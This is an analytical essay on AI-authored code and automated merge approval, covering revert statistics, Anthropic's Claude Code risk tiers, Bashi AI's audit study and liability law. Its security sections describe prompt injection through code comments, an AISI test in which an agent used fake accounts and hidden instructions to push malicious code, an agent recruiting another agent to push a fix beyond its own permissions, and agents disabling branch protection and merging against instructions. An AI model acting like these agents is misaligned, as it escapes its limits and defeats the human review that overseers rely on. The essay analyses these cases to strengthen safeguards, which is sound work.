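Intercom reverted AI-written changes about a tenth as often as changes written by people. The rates were 0.53% and 5.39% for backend changes (code that runs on its servers), and 0.22% and 2.00% for frontend changes, which affect what users see. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not who approved it, so they don't show whether the automatically approved fifth is safe.

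They don't show that agents write better code either. Suppose a simple change has a 0.5% chance of ending in a revert and a difficult one has a 5.5% chance, no matter who writes it. If agents write all the simple changes and people write all the difficult ones, people's code will seem eleven times as risky. Honeycomb raises a similar problem with approvals. If machines approve the easy changes, people are left with the hard ones, and the revert rate for human-reviewed code rises even if the reviewers are as good as before.

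Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while Intercom doubled how often it released code, so downtime per release fell by about two-thirds. Downtime is a more useful measure than reverts because users notice it, and they may never notice a revert. But automatic approval may have had little to do with the drop, because the figure covers all changes and downtime also falls when engineers repair faults faster.

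Honeycomb also warns against adopting the 19% as a target. A company could reach the same share by approving every change under 20 lines. The timeout conflict affects only one line, so that rule would approve it with either timeout value.

### The Claude Code team's three tiers

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang and two co-authors write that the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. An engineer can therefore meet this goal by preparing a low-risk change with Claude and merging it without anyone else's approval. The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairs can use up the time saved on review.

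The number of changes is a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Even at two minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 125 people a full eight-hour day.

In Claude Code's own repository, a classifier reads each change and assigns it to one of three risk tiers, which @IT sets out:

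| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions that a feature flag controls | None, if the automated review and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

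A second classifier then decides whether a person should review a change even though its tier doesn't require it, which guards against mistakes by the first. Suppose the first classifier puts 8 of 100 dangerous changes in the low tier, the same share of security changes that Vercel's classifier puts there. If the second catches half of them, four get through. It will catch fewer if it tends to miss the same things as the first, which is likely when the danger lies outside the code that both classifiers read. It will also send some harmless changes to people, but each adds only one unnecessary review.

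Some files need human review regardless of the classifiers' results. paddo's list includes billing, the auto-updater and the CI files. Including the CI files is especially sensible because an agent that could freely edit them could switch off the tests that its next change has to pass.

According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, so a high-risk change needs approval from two people. A low-risk change needs no human approval, only a clean result from the automated checks.

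The team seems to have moved towards these tiers gradually. In July, Willison reported from a public session on Claude Code that people still reviewed critical changes, while the team relied more and more on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. By then, 65% of the team's merged product engineering pull requests came from Claude Tag, which takes requests in the chat program Slack.

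### What happens after the approval

Approved changes go through a merge queue, which runs all the checks again on the newest version of the main branch. New behaviour then usually goes behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. The team turns it on for Anthropic's employees first, then releases it to the public through a channel called latest, and later through one called stable. The change's author and an engineer on call that week watch for reverts and incidents.

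Suppose the change raises a timeout to 10000 and employees complain that a page hangs. The engineer on call can turn off the flag within moments, which returns the timeout to 5000 while somebody works out what went wrong. Without a flag, the team would have to revert the change or write a fix, then build and release the program again. After an incident, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught the problem.

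These precautions are a good reason to accept less review before the merge, but they have limits. A flag controls only the code behind it. If the same pull request updates a library that the whole program uses, turning off the flag doesn't undo the update. And employees may not have the old computers or unusual settings that trigger a fault.

Code added behind a flag is usually riskiest when somebody turns the flag on, which may be weeks after the merge. Turning it on may not change the code, so there may be no new pull request to classify. A team that copies the low tier should also decide who may turn on a flag and whether anyone has to read the code first.

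The Claude Code team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person. For now, someone has to notice the rise and decide to act. Vercel's stopping limits were loose, but the company set them before the trial.

### Fewer reverts per merge, perhaps more in total

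From June to September, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Both figures are Anthropic's own. A lower share doesn't mean fewer reverts, though. Suppose the team started with 1,000 merges and a revert rate of 2%, then exactly doubled its merges and cut the rate by exactly 40%:

```
before:  1,000 merges × 2.0% = 20 reverts
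after:   2,000 merges × 1.2% = 24 reverts
```

That is 20% more reverts in total. The 2% is invented, but the increase is the same for any starting rate, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. To keep total reverts constant, a team that doubles its merges has to halve its revert rate, and one that merges 2.5 times as much has to cut it by 60%. We can't tell from "more than doubled" and "more than 40%" whether the team's total rose or fell.

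Whether 24 reverts are worse than 20 depends on what the extra changes achieved. The team merged twice as many changes with a fifth more failures, which many companies would accept. But the total number of failures is what affects users and the engineer on call.

The share of merges that are reverted can also fall without any change becoming safer. Suppose the original 1,000 changes still have a revert rate of 2%, and the extra 1,000 are all documentation and other low-risk work with a rate of 0.4%, close to what Vercel found for low-risk changes that people had reviewed. There would then be 20 + 4 = 24 reverts in 2,000 merges, or 1.2%, a 40% fall due entirely to the different mix of changes. Revert rates for each tier would show whether this happened.

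Feature flags also make the revert count harder to interpret. An engineer can deal with a fault by turning off a flag and later merging a correction, without reverting anything. A team that puts more of its code behind flags will therefore revert less often, even if it makes just as many mistakes. The incident rate would help, but the headline figures cover only reverts.

The team also changed its rules for repeat AI reviews. After the pull request that went through more than 50 rounds in one night, the team examined the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of them had been there since the first round. The reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. After the rule change, the share of internal pull requests that passed after a single round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

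This saves time, but a reviewer can also finish sooner by reporting fewer real bugs. To check for this, the team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, and engineers who knew the code confirmed where each bug was. The team runs the AI reviewer on this collection every day and scores it again whenever the prompts, tools or model change. According to paddo, the team drops any change that doesn't improve the score. Few teams test their human reviewers this well, although the collection can contain only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

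### The same model at every step

paddo agrees with the team that asking whether a person read the code is a poor way to judge risk. The objection is to the reviewers, all of which are Claude. Most of the code is Claude's as well, so a low-risk change can reach main after one model has written it, searched it for bugs and voted on the findings. If the classifiers also use Claude, a single blind spot could affect every step.

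paddo tested whether models repeat their mistakes by having several of them redo real changes from a working codebase and grading the results with the tests written for the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at different effort settings, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs.

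These are a few examples that paddo chose to report, and they concern writing code rather than reviewing it, but they suggest that some misses are consistent. A second company's model often did better, though every model failed on one change. This is a reason to have another model check changes in the low-risk tier in particular, since no person will.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

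Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of how all the program's parts work together. According to @IT, the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand a part of the code asks Claude, which takes a few minutes to explain the code as it currently stands.

Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a related habit of asking Claude about code before asking its author. Because Claude now helps with every pull request, the person whose name is on a change may not be able to explain it.

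InfoQ reports that practitioners are testing the team's claim. Some had raised the main objection months earlier. *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), from the software company mabl, describes a meeting after one of the company's first projects with a new agent framework, where a teammate worried less about bad code than about merging a change that no one had ever understood. A developer who writes code by hand has to form some picture of how it works, but one who accepts an agent's version can skip that step. mabl says the problem appears later, when something breaks and the responsible developer has no such picture to start from, or when a reviewer accepts a diff without being able to judge it.

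Addy Osmani, an Anthropic engineer and one of Wang's co-authors, had given a similar warning in March. Playtech's *Anthropic avertizează asupra unei noi probleme provocate de AI* describes his essay on "comprehension debt", the gap that builds up when AI produces code faster than people can read, check and understand it. Repairs then take longer because nobody knows how the broken part works. The article also cites the journalist Paul Vigna's point that companies had this problem before AI. Some banks, for example, depend on old systems in programming languages that new engineers no longer learn.

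The team's claim is easier to defend than it sounds, because probably nobody has ever fully understood a large program. Human authors also forget what they wrote, or leave. An explanation generated from the current code may well be more accurate than a colleague's memory of how it worked last year.

But an explanation of the code can't give reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why a developer chose a timeout of 5000. Claude may also explain code with the same misunderstanding it had when writing it, and an engineer who hasn't formed their own understanding of the code will struggle to notice.

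This matters most for the two upper tiers, which rely on people who can judge whether a risky change is right. They may lose that skill if they stop reading the easier changes. The team partly addresses this by working in open channels, where anyone can see what others are building, join a discussion and give feedback on code they aren't responsible for. This keeps people informed about plans but helps less when someone has to find a fault urgently.

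Revert rates can't settle the disagreement. A better test would be to give engineers real faults, some in code that a person had reviewed and some in code merged without human review, and measure how long they take to find the cause with Claude's help. If the times are similar, the team is probably right for most purposes.

### Amp and StrongDM

At Amp, which makes a coding agent, agents have even more power after the merge. Ball writes in *Joy & Curiosity #105* that they can release code to users, monitor the release, read logs, turn on feature flags, send emails and grant customers credits. They can do everything Ball can except write to the database. Blocking database writes removes one of the main ways to cause damage that a revert can't undo, but the agents can still send emails, which can't be undone either.

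Ball also makes a good case against routine approvals. Someone at another company who spots a small flaw often has to open a pull request, explain the change and wait for approval. They may have ten requests open and have to keep updating each one as main changes. Some people presumably stop making these fixes, and revert rates and incident counts don't include the fixes they skip.

Instead of trusting its agents, Amp asks them for "irrefutable proof" that their work is right. This should work well for a claim such as "the upload now finishes", but it works less well for the timeout conflict, where the program runs with either value. Ball gives no figures on defects or incidents, and Amp has a commercial interest in companies giving agents more to do.

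StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to servers and databases, went further in the written rules its AI team published in February 2026, which forbid people to write or review code. The team checks the program's behaviour instead, using scenarios that describe what users should be able to do. It keeps these outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't tailor their work to them. For example, a scenario in which an order of exactly 100 euros should get free delivery would expose the faulty condition `total > 100` without anyone reading that line.

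People still have to use their judgement, but to choose which scenarios matter instead of to review each change. That may be a better use of their time, because a scenario checks every later change, while a review covers only one. But scenarios, like tests, cover only what somebody thought of. An access-control product can pass every scenario about what users should be able to do and still let the wrong person in through a route nobody imagined. The rules alone don't show how often that happens.

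### Policies as a product

The Claude Approvals beta, which covers GitHub repositories on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, lets a team write down which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. This policy is a file in the repository, so the team can discuss and track changes to it as it would with code. The team should require a person to approve any edit to that file. Otherwise, an agent could propose a looser policy and Claude could approve it.

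The observe-only mode that Anthropic recommends for most customers lets a team compare Claude's decisions with people's and look for changes that Claude would have approved but a person stopped. If the team finds none among 300 changes that Claude would have approved, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for Vercel's reverts. The comparison works only if reviewers decide before they see Claude's answer, and it can't reveal mistakes that both Claude and the reviewer missed.

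Anthropic promotes Claude Approvals with the Claude Code team's results, though ITPro reports that it also calls Claude's review there "one layer of a broader process". A customer who turns on Claude Approvals doesn't automatically get that team's merge queue, feature flags, staged releases or employees who try each feature first. Without those, a mistaken approval is likely to do more harm.

Since September, every Copilot review on GitHub has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which has no effect on merging. Copilot's approvals are a separate feature and are off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to each organization, which can leave it to each repository. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot to certain file paths, according to GitHub. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved,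 GitHub dismisses the approval and the author has to request another review. GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how often the assessments are right.

File paths are a cruder guide to risk than a classifier that reads the change, but they are more predictable. A misleading pull request description can't make a path rule classify a payment file as documentation. However, a path rule treats a corrected comment and a new timeout in the same settings file alike. Changes to a documentation folder can also be risky, since a page might include a command that deletes data when a customer runs it.

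Copilot's approvals count towards the required number once an administrator enables this, unlike agents' approvals on the Claude Code team. A repository that requires two approvals may then need only one from a person, or none if it requires just one. Requiring a code owner's approval prevents this, but Anthropic says teams should also give every path an owner, make sure every owner is a person, and turn off the ability to bypass the rules.

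A team that wants a low tier only for documentation could make one exception to that advice. It would leave the documentation folder without a code owner, let Copilot approve changes only there, and assign a human owner to every other path. This needs no classifier, and anyone on the team can predict which changes will wait for a person.

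## Malicious changes, borrowed accounts and responsibility

Teams sort changes by risk mainly to catch honest mistakes. An attacker will try to make a harmful change look routine, because the merge turns a stranger's code into code that people trust. Before the merge, the team can test a change in isolation or ignore it. Afterwards, colleagues copy the code onto their own machines, servers build it into the product with access to passwords and signing keys, and users install it because they trust the publisher. (CI checks also run proposed code before the merge, so a project should keep its passwords away from checks on strangers' changes.)

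### Instructions hidden in a change

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can label the two parts, but the labels don't reliably stop a model from following instructions that appear in the material. Prompt injection, which Vercel's trial had to guard against, can therefore work through a code comment, a pull request description or a documentation file.

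The damage depends on what the agent can do. An AI reviewer that can only comment may fail to report a bug, while one whose approval counts toward merging may let the bug into main. An agent that runs commands on a machine with stored passwords can do harm even if nobody merges the change. Agents that resolve conflicts are especially exposed, because an attacker can also write the commit messages and descriptions they use to work out what each developer wanted.

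Clinton says the threats Anthropic designs against include a prompt-injected agent that introduces a malicious change. Anthropic's developers run their coding agents on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses, which leaves a hijacked agent few places to send stolen data. But this restriction doesn't stop the agent from writing malicious code in the repository it was assigned to work on.

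To guard against a compromised review agent, Anthropic relies partly on using several, so that the others can catch what it lets through. As with ordinary bugs, this helps less if the reviewers share a base model, because the same hidden instruction could compromise them all.

Instructions in a code comment can't hijack a human reviewer, but a reviewer can still be wrong about who is submitting the code and what it does. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent used fake identities to press a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, and that the agent also hid instructions for AI tools that might review it. AISI had allowed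 internet access and switched off some of the model's safety filters, so the test shows that such an attempt is possible but not how often one would occur. It also shows why a second account's approval is worthless if the same agent controls both accounts.

### An agent that asked another agent for help

Agents can also combine their permissions when no attacker is involved. When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads the live system's logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix. It can only read those logs, write new documents and post in company channels, so it can't deploy the fix itself. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent, on its own initiative, asked another Claude agent over Slack to push the fix. The second agent could write code, but a human review gate stopped the change.

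Each agent had stayed within its own permissions, but the two together could do more than either could alone:

```
response agent:  read logs, write documents, post messages
coding agent:    read messages, change code, push
together:        turn something in the logs into a pushed change
```

The response agent was only trying to repair a fault, but an attacker might use the same route. Logs often contain text that outsiders typed, such as a name in a sign-up form, and an instruction hidden in that text could reach the response agent and, through it, the coding agent. If the coding agent had also been able to merge code, no step in this chain would have required a person.

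Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to include its access to other agents, and that a team should set those limits by controlling access and actions instead of relying on instructions or beliefs about what a model can do. The model upgrade supports this, because the agent then did something its designers hadn't expected. A team that had watched the old model behave well for months would have learned little about the new one. Anthropic still lets agents message one another on Slack, but it logs every message and treats agents as a possible insider threat.

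### Separation of duties

Companies have long divided sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete one alone. An employee who requests a payment, for example, shouldn't also approve it. In software, this separation of duties means that whoever writes a change shouldn't be its only approver. A dishonest developer then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and a thief who steals one account can't merge code using only that account.

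Agents make it harder to tell whether two parties were involved. If a developer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, two names appear on the pull request but only one person has made any decisions. (GitHub blocks this for its own cloud agent, as described earlier.) The names can also belong to two people while one agent acts for both. To check separation of duties, a team has to find out who controls each account, which a list of approvals doesn't show.

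### Agents behind a technical lead's account

Manji's study, cited earlier to show that an approval doesn't prove human review, gives the best available description of what happens when agents use people's accounts. The company in the study, Bashi AI, builds software that reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents. Its engineering team was Manji and two engineers.

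Manji ran many Claude Code agents in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, and they did what Manji had set them up to do. One of them reviewed the engineers' pull requests and then submitted approvals from that account, usually with a script that first confirmed all checks had passed on the newest version. GitHub required approval from an account other than the author's, and Manji's account met that condition.

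The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agent markers, or the account that opened the pull request, link 657 of these (84%) to agents. Manji also searched saved transcripts of the agents' work for approval and merge commands, and matched these commands to events on GitHub. The transcripts begin on 14 September. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

For each merge, Manji then recomputed whether the company's two main rules had held:

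```
passes if   another account approved the exact version merged,
            before the merge, and that approval still stood
       and  the latest required test run on that version
            started and succeeded before the merge
```

Excluding merges by dependency bots, the results were:

| Period | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could usually skip approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
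| 28 September to 2 October, rule in force with exceptions | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

The six failures in the last row came from one command. An agent merged a stack of pull requests into one another, seven merges in 58 seconds, before the tests on six of them had begun. Branch protection didn't cover those branches. The combined change later went through a fresh approval and test before it reached main, so the rule worked where the company had applied it.

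The second row is more worrying for security. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement for a single merge and then switched it back on, under a recorded emergency procedure. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, which they could do because Manji's account had administrator rights. If one of these agents had followed a hidden malicious instruction, branch protection would have done little to stop it.

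Written instructions did little to stop agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Over the following weeks, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but only 3 were backed by a full technical mechanism.

### What the approvals prove

All 263 merges into main from 3 October passed Manji's test, including the 71 where an agent had used Manji's account to submit the only approval. In 57 of those 71, the engineer's change also carried agent markers. An auditor checking those 57 would see two people, although one agent had worked on the change and another agent had approved it.

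The test compares accounts, versions and times, so it can't detect this. The other 192 merges, which engineers' accounts approved, are uncertain too. One engineer uses agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checks their findings and decides what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. GitHub's records alone don't prove that a person made the decision for any of the 263 merges.

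By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor to test them. Manji also expects the auditor to interpret the approvals as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose how agents submitted them. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet.

GitHub also records a conditional approval as an ordinary one. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody correct a figure, and both merged without the correction. A reviewer who wants something fixed first should request changes, which blocks the merge.

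The findings come from one small company, Bashi AI, and the period in which every merge into main passed lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the engineers and chose which incidents to report. But the weakness would exist at a company of any size, because GitHub would record an approval from a borrowed account in the same way.

The 71 approvals fell within 14 days, or about five a day. Removing the doubt would have taken Manji about an hour and a quarter a day, assuming 15 minutes for each approval.

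### Keeping agents out of the count

Copilot's approvals are more transparent, because they appear under Copilot's own name. But GitHub can count them towards the required total, so an auditor who checks only that every change had two approvals won't notice that one came from a bot.

The available safeguards address different weaknesses, so a team needs several of them:

| Safeguard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
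|---|---|---|
| A required number of approvals | Stops an author from merging alone | A bot's approval may count |
| A code owner's approval, with only people as owners | Stops bots from meeting the rule | An agent may use an owner's account |
| Separate accounts for agents | Shows which actions were theirs | Their approvals may still count |
| No access for agents to owners' credentials | Keeps an owner's approval personal | The owner may approve without reading |
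| A logged reason for each approval | Lets people check decisions later | The agent may have written the reason itself |

Besides the code-owner rule, Anthropic tells teams to keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Manji explains that separate accounts aren't enough because, on GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The rule that counts approvals therefore has to exclude agents. Manji proposes that agents keep opening, pushing and merging changes, but that only people be able to approve as code owners or change the protection settings. This is still only a proposal, and three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account.

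Logged reasons are most useful for finding repeated mistakes. Clinton describes how Anthropic logs each automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and how people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. If reviewers checked a random 5% of approvals, they would have a 64% chance of checking at least one of 20 wrong approvals in a month, but only a 5% chance of checking a single malicious change. Weighting the sample by risk helps with changes that look dangerous, but an attacker will try to make the change look safe.

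An agent's own note that a person agreed isn't independent evidence either. As Manji points out, the person's decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use.

### Must a person answer for every change?

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects the views of several well-known programmers who hold that a person must take responsibility for AI-written code. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, writes, "I still treat every line as my responsibility". Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, and Mitchell Hashimoto asks people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review.

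One reason to make a person responsible for the code is that an agent can't bear the consequences of a mistake, as *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) notes about review tools in general. Another is that review and auditing developed around authors who could explain a change later, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that there is no colleague left to ask when an agent's session ends. A person who has promised to answer for the code has a reason to understand it before the session ends.

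Reviewers seem to want someone to be responsible for an agent's code after it merges. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners. They didn't reject agents' pull requests outright, but they were more willing to review them if it was clear who would maintain the code after the merge. The paper also cites a count of 1,000 popular repositories, of which 118 had an AI policy, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

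But naming a person doesn't ensure that they understand the change. Voss's *The Code You Did Not Write* gives the example of an engineer who runs `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line, at three in the morning. The engineer finds the name of a colleague who accepted the code from a model and can't explain it. In a survey reported by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

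An approver in this position takes the blame but has little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, find the same pattern in the documents of companies that sell coding agents. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation and records an approval. In the 121 documents they collected, they found no record that would show whether the user had evaluated a suggestion. The paper is a preprint. Other readers refuted five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documents, and Farrag and Saber have since corrected them.

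*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a developer who relies too much on AI and approves a change because of a confident but misleading security report. It warns that blame would then be hard to assign, and proposes leaving the final decision to merge with human reviewers. That makes clear who approved the merge, but a human reviewer could still be misled by the same report.

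The objection is a better reason to give approvers what they need to do the job than to have nobody answer for the code. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and asks whether approving a large agent-written pull request amounts to meaningful control. It advises teams to keep such requests small enough to review and to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, such as how long a new feature keeps users' data, which can look like a technical detail.

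When a change merges without review, it makes more sense to hold the person who set the policy responsible than the developer who started the agent. If an engineering manager decides that timeout changes are low risk and one of them breaks the upload page, the manager's decision allowed it to merge unreviewed. The company would learn very little from blaming the developer.

### What auditors and the law require

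Under SOC 2's rule on changes, CC8.1, a company should authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. According to Manji, the rule doesn't prescribe review by two people, which fits Vercel's argument for its own system. But Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence, so the 71 approvals are a problem for its audit. A company whose written policy allowed agents to approve changes could have reported them as they were. SLSA, a set of security standards for software supply chains, is stricter, since under its draft two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch.

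The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, the section bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

The section doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do, because a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill describes the state's older rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the new section only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

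The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability goes further for consumers. It counts software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products launched on that day, so the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date.

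Suppose a company that makes heating controllers merges an agent's update without review, and the update overheats a boiler and damages a kitchen. In a California negligence case, the missing review could help show a lack of care, while a thorough review could help the company defend itself. Under the EU directive, the company can be liable with or without a review if the update made the product defective. It can't avoid liability by saying that the controller was safe when sold, because the directive also covers defects caused by software updates under the company's control.

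The directive never mentions code review, so Voss goes further than the text in writing that failing to review code becomes evidence against the company. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions in normal use. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A missing review would matter more directly if a separate safety law required one.

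The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, so a business can't use it to claim for lost sales. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so an unpaid maintainer who accepted malicious code normally wouldn't be liable under it. A company that built the same code into a product it sells could be liable, and an attacker's involvement wouldn't reduce what the company owes the injured person.

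Neither the EU's AI Act nor its product liability directive requires a human to approve each merge. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Farrag and Saber point out that it doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk. The directive places liability on manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, and doesn't list the employee who approved the change. If the kitchen's owner wins, the heating company has to pay, no matter who approved the change.
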